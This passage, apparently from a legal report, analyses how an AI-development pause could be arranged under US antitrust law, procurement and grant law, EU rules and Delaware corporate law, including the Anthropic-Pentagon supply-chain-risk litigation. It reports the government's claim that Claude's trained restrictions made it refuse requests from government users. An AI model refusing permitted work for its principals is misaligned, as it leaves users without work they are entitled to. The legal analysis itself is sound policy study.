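Finally, a law can order all four companies to pause. Companies that obey a binding order have not conspired, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. Merger law already makes companies wait before they complete a large deal.

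| How the pause comes about | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Position under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | No | Lawful |
| Rivals pause after a public call | Only if they made commitments to one another | Lawful if each decides independently |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | Probably, if each joins because the others do | Uncertain; a court might use the rule of reason |
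| Rivals sign a pausing agreement | Yes | High risk of outright condemnation |
| A law orders the pause | No | Lawful, as long as they do only what the law requires |

### What rivals may tell one another

Companies need information to check that a competitor has paused, but exchanging it can itself be unlawful. Courts usually judge such exchanges under the rule of reason and are most suspicious when a few large companies share current or future plans that they would normally keep secret. An exchange can also be evidence of a wider agreement.

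Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Forum has published very few details of how this sharing works. ProMarket, a competition policy publication, warns that an alliance of AI companies sharing sensitive information risks breaking section 1.

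The antitrust risk depends mainly on what the companies share. A report that a certain type of prompt defeats a model's safeguards helps other developers fix the same flaw and reveals little about when anyone will launch a product. A construction schedule or a chip order shows how much computing power a competitor will have next year, but a company would need that information to verify a construction pause.

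An independent inspector could reduce this problem by reading each company's orders and schedules and telling the others only whether that company had kept its commitments. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this for work on AI models. This would make exchanging information safer, but it would not make an unlawful agreement to pause lawful.

### Protection for lobbying and for obeying the law

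Competitors can work together to persuade the government to restrict their whole industry. The Supreme Court protected this kind of joint lobbying from antitrust liability in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), in which railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. The four AI companies could therefore jointly draft a bill that would force all of them to pause.

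Competing companies cannot agree to pause in order to put pressure on Congress. In the 1980s, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., agreed to refuse new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was unlawful per se, even though its aim was to change the law and many people thought the cause was good.

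Companies are protected for obeying the law only when they were legally required to act. Encouragement from officials, even from the White House, is not enough. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court replied in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that Congress had not given those officials the power to grant immunity.

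President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. These commitments carry little antitrust risk because none of them limits output. But if the companies added a limit on training, the president's signature would not protect them from antitrust liability.

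A state can also authorise companies to restrict competition if it clearly adopts that policy and its officials actively supervise their conduct. But the state could not easily bind developers that train their models elsewhere.

### Guidance, standards and joint research

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust enforcement, gives similar advisory opinions. The process can take a week or less, as it did in April 2020 when the department approved a plan by medical distributors to coordinate supplies of protective equipment.

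A letter would be useful for a joint testing programme, but it would not stop *Buist*. It does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the department can change its mind. To get one, the companies must also describe exactly what they plan to do, and a plaintiff could later quote that description.

Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC reissue general guidance on cooperation between competitors and specify when a pausing arrangement would come under the rule of reason. The agencies published joint guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them in 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry on the subject, and several commenters have asked for protection for AI safety work. Courts often give weight to such guidelines but do not have to follow them.

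Congress has given limited protection to joint research and standard-setting. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If a venture's members notify the government within 90 days, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. AI companies could use the Act to develop safety tests together.

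Competing companies could not use the antitrust protections of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act for a pause, because the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research. Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004, but it does not cover the companies that take part in setting a standard. Courts also look closely at how those companies behave. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had filled a standards meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit. They raised safety concerns about plastic, but the Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as protected lobbying.

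A published standard that each company can choose to follow is therefore much safer than a promise to stop work whenever a competitor fails to meet it. Felstead's earlier paper proposes new legislation based on existing frameworks for joint research and information sharing. Such a law could cover most of the cooperation he lists, including joint testing, incident reports and shared computing for safety work. To allow a pause, the law would have to remove the exclusion that protects independent research.

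### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to the waiver that Amodei wanted, and it is already law. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, but the termination clause expressly exempts section 708, so it stays in force even if the other powers lapse.

The president, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The government can then invite companies to make a voluntary agreement, and a federal official must supervise their meetings. The attorney general must consult the FTC chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. An agreement can last up to five years. Companies that follow it have a defence in civil and criminal antitrust cases, including private suits, unless they acted in order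 to break the antitrust laws.

The section also gives companies a defence to breach-of-contract claims if action under the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. This defence could be worth more than the antitrust protection to the hypothetical data centre, which owes $9 billion on equipment orders. The company would still have to minimise its suppliers' losses.

The government has used section 708 to coordinate shipping and, from August 2020, the production and distribution of medical supplies during the pandemic. Those agreements were meant to increase or organise supply, so an agreement to build less would be a new use of the section. The statute defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, which would fit Amodei's fear of an attack on the internet better than a general concern about the pace of AI. A challenger would probably answer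 that Congress passed a production statute, and could point to the Supreme Court's narrow reading of IEEPA in the tariff case.

The political obstacle is greater than the legal one because the president must approve the agreement. Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

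### The dispute over a new exemption

Only Congress can remove the threat of antitrust lawsuits from customers, states and federal agencies alike. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that, at one stage of negotiations earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. Congress had not enacted such an exemption when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued.

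The argument for such a law is that the present uncertainty discourages useful cooperation as well as collusion. A company lawyer who advises against joining a safety meeting bears none of the risk that the meeting might have reduced. Felstead notes that a company might spend years in litigation even if it eventually wins, but he opposes giving AI laboratories a general exemption.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that large AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration has rejected the request, calling it "moat-digging," which means making it harder for new competitors to catch up. The leading companies have the most to gain if everyone slows down, because they keep their customers while challengers lose the chance to overtake them.

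Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar objection, though he supports regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but he does not think the industry should regulate itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that companies can structure safety talks without one. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. They are right about testing and incident reports, but the companies wanted the exemption for an agreement to slow down, which is harder to fit into existing law.

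Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but would welcome guidance or a prompt business review letter. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, and a third doubted that, after *Professional Engineers*, agencies should weigh safety against competition at all. At least one thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to prevent a slippery slope.

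Even a narrow exemption would leave room for lawsuits, because courts interpret exemptions strictly. Congress once allowed universities to agree on how to calculate financial aid, provided they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. Former students sued a group of leading universities in 2022, alleging that some had broken that condition. Several of the universities denied it but together paid more than $280 million to settle. An AI exemption that covered only "safety" discussions would lead to similar disputes over whether a discussion of release dates qualified.

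Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Anthropic has meanwhile taken some steps alone. Lobbying and unilateral action are much safer under section 1 than an agreement between competitors. If Congress passed such a law, it would also bind developers that would never have signed an agreement.

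### Article 101 in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development, or investment". The European Commission enforced this part of the rule in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the agreement.

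Unlike American law, Article 101 allows companies to defend any type of agreement, at least in principle. They must prove that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, and that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must also be indispensable and leave some real competition in the market.

Some agreements to stop making a product have met this test. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to phase out their least efficient models. It counted the benefit to the environment as well as buyers' lower electricity bills. Its 2023 guidelines still allow companies to rely on such wider benefits, as long as the consumers affected by the agreement are a substantial part of the group that benefits.

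AI companies could argue that their customers would share in the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, an argument *Professional Engineers* largely rules out in the United States. This would still be hard to prove, because nobody can measure how much a 90-day pause would reduce the risk, whereas the washing machine makers could estimate how much electricity their agreement would save. The Commission could also ask why common safety tests would not be enough. A pause that starts only after a specific test failure and ends when the developer fixes the problem would have a better chance of being allowed than a general slowdown.

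British law has almost the same structure. In 2023, the UK competition authority published guidance that makes it easier for companies to justify agreements on climate change, but not on AI safety.

The largest AI companies sell in all these markets, so they would need to comply with each set of rules. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for an agreement made abroad that affects competition in the EU.

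## Using public contracts and funding to slow a project

A government that has no power to forbid a data centre may still be one of the owner's customers or be paying part of the cost. It can stop buying or paying without showing that the project is dangerous or getting the owner's rivals to agree. But it can withdraw only its own money, so a company that loses a public contract can carry on building with private finance.

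### The government as customer

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private buyer, may choose its suppliers and set the terms of its purchases. Congress has since added many rules about fair competition for contracts, but an agency that wants to end a purchase still gets most of its powers to do so from the contract itself. BOEM, by contrast, needed authority from a statute or regulation to stop the wind farms.

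The remedies also differ. A contractor that loses its contract usually has to bring any claim to the Court of Federal Claims or a board of contract appeals, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to keep buying. An agency that stops buying is therefore much less likely to face the kind of injunction that defeated BOEM.

Courts check whether a government is really acting as a customer. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck the policy down because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct unrelated to them. A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), after President Clinton barred large federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Both decisions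 relied on a federal labour statute that did not allow the extra penalty, so they do not rule out every purchasing policy with a wider aim. But a government that refused to deal with anyone building a large data centre would likely face the same objection.

### Stop-work orders

A stop-work order lets a federal agency interrupt a contract while it decides whether to continue the work. The standard clause, long numbered 52.242-15 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), allows the agency's contracting officer to order the contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days. The contractor must comply and keep its costs down. Before the 90 days end, the officer must cancel the order or terminate the work it covers, unless both sides agree to a longer stop.

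If the officer cancels the order, the contractor can claim more time and a higher price to cover the costs of the interruption. It normally has 30 days after the stoppage ends to make the claim. If the officer terminates the contract for convenience instead, the settlement includes those costs.

The clause is optional in many contracts, and the standard terms for commercial products and services do not include it. An agency that buys cloud computing on those terms may have no right to order a pause unless it negotiated one. Construction contracts have a separate clause that sets no fixed limit on the length of a suspension, but the government must pay the builder's extra costs, without profit, if the suspension is unreasonably long.

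The government began rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in 2025, and agencies adopted new text before the formal rulemaking. Clause numbers and wording therefore vary with the date of the contract. The parties' rights depend on the version in their own contract, so an official should read that version before relying on a clause number from an older edition.

### Termination for convenience

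The government can end most of its contracts without alleging that the contractor did anything wrong. Under the main clause for fixed-price contracts, traditionally 52.249-2, the contracting officer only has to decide that termination is in the government's interest and give written notice. The contractor then stops work, cancels its subcontracts and has up to a year to submit a settlement proposal.

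The government pays for completed work, the costs incurred on unfinished work, a fair profit on that work and the reasonable cost of winding up. It does not pay the profit the contractor expected on work not yet done. The commercial terms, traditionally 52.212-4, use a simpler formula. The contractor receives a share of the price equal to the percentage of work done, plus reasonable charges that the termination caused.

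The government's right to terminate a contract for convenience is so well established that courts may read it into a contract that omits it. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army cancelled a housing project in Louisiana after deciding to close the base. The contract had no termination clause, but the court held that regulations required one and denied the builder its expected profits.

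The main limit on the government's right to terminate a contract is that it must not act in bad faith. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy had promised a contractor all its pest control work at certain sites while knowing of a cheaper provider, and then gave that provider the work. The court would not let the Navy use the termination clause to escape its promise. Later courts have read *Torncello* narrowly. They presume that officials act in good faith, and a contractor generally needs clear and convincing evidence that officials meant to injure it. If the contractor proves bad faith, the termination becomes a breach of contract (the section on paying for a roll-back covers the damages).

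An agency that ends a cloud contract because it no longer wants to support rapid AI development would probably be within its rights, since a change of policy is not bad faith. Its legal position would be weaker if it ended the contract because the company's chief executive had criticised the agency. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish haulier said he had lost his county contract for criticising the commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, although courts must weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer.

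### Refusing to renew

Many federal contracts run for one year and give the government options to extend them for several more. The agency can let an option lapse and pay only for the work already done. The contractor usually has no claim, because it never had a right to the extra years. *Umbehr*'s First Amendment limit on retaliation for a contractor's speech still applies, since the county in that case had prevented a contract's automatic renewal.

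Not renewing a contract is the cheapest way for a public customer to withdraw, but the customer has to wait until the contract ends. By then, a data centre's owner could have spent the project's last $5 billion.

### Excluding a supplier

An agency can also bar a company from future federal contracts. Under the ordinary procedure, called debarment, an official must give the company notice and a chance to respond, and must find a serious cause such as fraud or a record of failing to perform. The bar generally covers the whole executive branch, limits subcontracting, and usually lasts no more than three years. Agencies may let existing contracts continue.

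The government owes a properly debarred company no compensation for contracts it might have won. But debarment is meant to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, and the rules forbid using it as punishment. Refusing to slow a lawful project would be weak grounds for calling a company unreliable. An agency can suspend a company more quickly than it can debar one, while it investigates suspected misconduct, but the agency must have evidence and an immediate need to act.

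### Conditions on grants

A funder, unlike most customers, can ask for its money back. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support chip plants in the United States. A recipient must agree not to expand certain chip production in China or other countries of concern for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. If the recipient breaks that agreement, the Commerce Department can recover the full award.

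Grant conditions also discourage delay. For major awards, the Commerce Department must set dates for starting and finishing the project, and it recovers a growing share of the grant if the company misses them. A hold imposed by another federal agency could therefore require the company to repay part of its grant. Commerce can waive repayment if it finds that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay, but it must notify Congress.

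The government has more influence over a company through money it has not yet paid than through money it would have to recover. The Commerce Department pays CHIPS awards in stages as companies meet milestones, so it can withhold the next payment if a company has broken the terms. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion, mostly from CHIPS grants it had awarded but not paid, in return for about 10% of the company. It also gave up its repayment rights over $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. The deal required Intel's consent because an agency usually cannot add a new condition to a signed award on its own.

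An agency can also end some ordinary grants because they no longer serve its priorities, if the law and the award's terms allow it. The agency generally pays costs that the recipient properly incurred before the termination and could not cancel. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), a divided Supreme Court indicated that recipients who want terminated grants reinstated must usually bring those claims in the Court of Federal Claims.

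Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use funding or any other benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to provide the benefit. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use that money to control what recipients said outside the funded programme.

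The government could probably lawfully require a subsidised chip plant to pass a safety review before its second phase, because the condition concerns the project it is funding and no one has a constitutional right to build a subsidised factory. It could not lawfully require the company to stop criticising the review. When the federal government funds states, it must also state its conditions clearly in advance and cannot apply financial pressure so severe that the states have no real choice. Those limits could affect the December 2025 order on withholding money from states with "onerous AI laws".

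### The dispute over Claude

The most important recent case about excluding a supplier began with a dispute over contract terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses".

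Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

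On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

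Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March under two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology to disrupt it or deny its use. Both require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

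Challenges under § 4713 must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March Anthropic sued there and in California.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. The only risk assessment, a four-page memo, said the danger had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted similar restrictions for two years, during which it gave the company a top secret clearance.

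The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had quietly refused the terms. Lin held that the government had not proved this. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the official who had written the memo told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

Lin also distinguished between the government's powers as a customer and as a sovereign. The balancing test from *Umbehr* applies when an agency ends a contract or refuses to award one. Lin held that it did not apply to the ban on Anthropic, which covered all agencies and private companies' dealings with the company, and so went far beyond managing contracts. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test anyway. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on private dealings.

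The designation also fell short of the statute and the Pentagon's own regulations. Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The regulations required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, but the memo came from the official negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the record discussed less intrusive measures.

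Lin left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, had urged her to do this, arguing that the government did not need extraordinary powers to drop a vendor. The options it listed were termination for convenience, non-renewal, instructions to prime contractors not to use Anthropic on particular contracts and, in an extreme case, debarment.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case.

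### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit accepted that argument. In April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it heard the case. It contrasted "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

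Writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had discussed what seem to be the same incidents and thought they showed little. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked about the use of Claude, but Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection.

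| Issue | California court, on § 3252 and the wider bans | D.C. Circuit majority, on § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes; the law is about adversaries and covert acts | No; "manipulate" and "deny" do not imply a bad motive |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was notice after the decision enough? | No; the government showed no urgency | Yes; notice was prompt and Anthropic could contest the decision |
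| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful |

The rulings are partly compatible. Section 3252 refers to an adversary and § 4713 to any person, so Congress may have meant § 4713 to apply more broadly. The technical findings are also compatible, since a model can refuse a task because of its training even if nobody at Anthropic can access it. The courts disagree more directly about why the government acted.

CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the dispute over the statute's wording in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and asked what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading,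 any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk.

Her objection is strong, because software licences routinely restrict how customers use a product. The majority has a stronger argument when it says that an army needs to know whether its tools will work. That is a reason the Pentagon might stop using Claude, but it is less clear why it needed this statute to do so. Anthropic's lawyer told the court in May that the Pentagon could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In California the government answered that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Lin noted that the memo had never given this reason.

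### Where the Anthropic litigation stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that he did not give the advance notice Congress required, though the statute allows him to delay notice for an urgent national security reason.

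The D.C. Circuit had not announced by 20 November whether it would rehear Anthropic's case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose if the court reheard its case.

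For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts and from subcontracts for its work. The § 4713 ruling does not revive the government-wide ban or the ban on private dealings. Government lawyers accepted that even under § 3252, contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

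The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on AI, but an agency that wanted a supplier to slow down would struggle to use the same statute, because § 4713 concerns risks to the technology that the government uses. A company that refuses to pause construction of a data centre does not make its existing software less reliable. The agency would instead have to terminate the company's contract or decline to renew it.

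Anthropic's experience also suggests how much exclusion can slow a company. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. By November it was still reporting $900.9 billion in computing commitments. Lin's injunction had limited the damage, so those commitments do not show what a complete ban would have done.

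### Public contracts and state aid in the EU

EU law has no general equivalent of termination for convenience. The 2014 public procurement directive requires member states to let authorities end a contract in three situations: when a change to the contract is large enough to require a new competition, when the authority should have excluded the contractor from the start, and when an EU court finds that the award seriously breached EU law. National law and the contract determine whether an authority can also end it for policy reasons, and what it must pay.

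French authorities can end a contract in the public interest. The contractor is in principle entitled to compensation for lost profits, but the contract can limit it. Under the standard terms for supplies and services, the contractor receives certain costs it cannot otherwise recover, plus 5% of the value of the work not yet done unless the contract states another rate.

The directive also restricts changes to a contract. An authority that adds a long pause and raises the price to pay for it may have made a substantial change, which would require a new competition.

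Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, says the dispute could not take this form in Europe, but European governments have a related power. The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement lets an authority exclude a company that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security, and the authority can rely on secret evidence. In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers put a supplier on a debarment list on national security grounds, usually after notice and with a right of appeal.

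The EU controls subsidies more strictly than American law does. A member state must generally notify the European Commission of planned aid to a company and wait for approval before paying it, though the company can go ahead with the project without the aid. If the state pays before approval and the Commission finds the aid incompatible with EU rules, the state must recover it with interest. The Commission has ten years to order recovery. The company usually cannot object that it relied on the government's promise, because it could have checked whether the Commission had approved the aid.

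A member state must recover aid when the European Commission orders it to, even if the state objects. Ireland fought for years against a Commission order to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, and lost in the EU's highest court in 2024. For a subsidised chip plant, the Commission could issue such an order after the company has spent the aid on construction.

### Ending the invented cloud contract

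Suppose a federal agency terminates the hypothetical company's $400 million cloud contract for convenience after the company has done $120 million of work and received $100 million. The agency owes the remaining $20 million plus reasonable settlement costs, such as the cost of ending subcontracts. If the $120 million is the company's cost rather than the contract price, which already includes profit, the agency also owes a fair profit on that work. The company receives no profit on the $280 million of canceled work.

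The table uses contract prices and assumes a 10% profit margin.

| How the contract ends | What the government still has to pay |
|---|---|
| It runs to completion | $300 million, for which it receives the remaining services |
| Termination for convenience | $20 million plus settlement costs |
| Termination on the French standard terms | $20 million plus $14 million, and certain unrecovered costs |
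| Termination that a US court finds was in bad faith | $20 million plus other damages, which could include $28 million of lost profit |

A lawful termination would therefore cost the company $28 million in expected profit, about as much as a nine-day delay to its data centre. A threat to terminate would be more persuasive if the company expected much larger federal contracts later, or if its private customers were likely to cancel their contracts too.

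## What directors may agree to

Directors decide whether a company gives in to a threat to cancel a contract, or agrees to pause when nobody can force it to. At least in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, the common claim that directors must refuse because a pause costs money and they owe shareholders the highest possible profit is mostly wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related argument about markets, that investors have bet on speed and so will not let AI companies slow down. Investors may well push companies not to slow down.

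### What Delaware directors owe

Directors of Delaware companies owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had breached their duty, even though the sale price was well above the shares' market price. Delaware has since let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do so. That protection does not cover the duty of loyalty, which requires directors to act in good faith and to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

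When directors make an informed decision in good faith and without a conflict of interest, the business judgment rule prevents courts from second-guessing it unless it had no rational purpose. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued because the baseball team refused to install floodlights, which every other major league team had. The team's president thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case without asking whether night games would have made more money. Delaware courts take much the same approach.

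Directors can therefore accept a loss now to avoid a larger one later. They can even give away some of the company's money. According to Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, charitable gifts were once thought to be beyond a board's powers but are now allowed.

The claim that directors must maximise profit has some basis. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified advertising site Craigslist because the site's founders openly wanted to protect its public-service culture rather than its value to shareholders. Directors of an ordinary company should therefore be able to explain how a pause helps the company, for example by avoiding an accident, a lawsuit or the loss of customers. They have less freedom once they decide to sell control, because *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) then requires them to seek the best price reasonably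 available.

### Breaking the law and ignoring danger

Directors may not break the law, even when doing so would be profitable. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations, a Delaware judge explained that directors who knowingly seek profit through illegal acts are disloyal to the company. A board therefore cannot ignore a valid stop order on the grounds that the fine is smaller than the cost of delay.

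Directors must also oversee serious risks. Under *In re Caremark* (1996), they breach the duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. These claims rarely succeed, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) survived an early challenge. It concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. Two years later a court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, and insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

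Directors who ignore a credible safety warning are probably at greater legal risk than directors who study it and pause. But *Caremark* does not require a board to pause whenever someone warns of a danger. Courts have also been reluctant to apply it to ordinary business risks, such as Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, and have not settled how it applies to an AI danger that involves no violation of law.

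### An order, a request and a promise

An authority might ask a board to obey a lawful order, to pause voluntarily, or to promise now that the company will stop whenever an outside body tells it to.

A government order to pause is the easiest case for directors. They must obey it if it is valid, and they can challenge it in court while complying, as the wind developers did. If the pause is voluntary, the business judgment rule protects directors who inform themselves and decide in good faith.

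An advance promise is harder because the directors give up a decision they would otherwise make later, with better information. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts the board in charge of the company's business unless the statute or its charter provides otherwise. If the board must stop work when an inspector orders it to, it is no longer fully in charge of that business.

The argument for such promises is that a board may find it hardest to stop when stopping matters most. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the promises to rules that stock exchanges wrote in calm periods, requiring themselves to suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount. They also want companies to say whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors continued.

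Anthropic's safety policy, which was public but not binding, shows how weak a promise can be if the company is free to change it. According to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### The Moelis decision and the statute that followed

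The main recent case on contracts that restrict a board concerns Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When it listed its shares in 2014, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, who kept voting control. The agreement required the board to get his consent for a long list of actions and to give his nominees a proportionate number of seats on every committee. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 Judge Travis Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down most of the terms it challenged.

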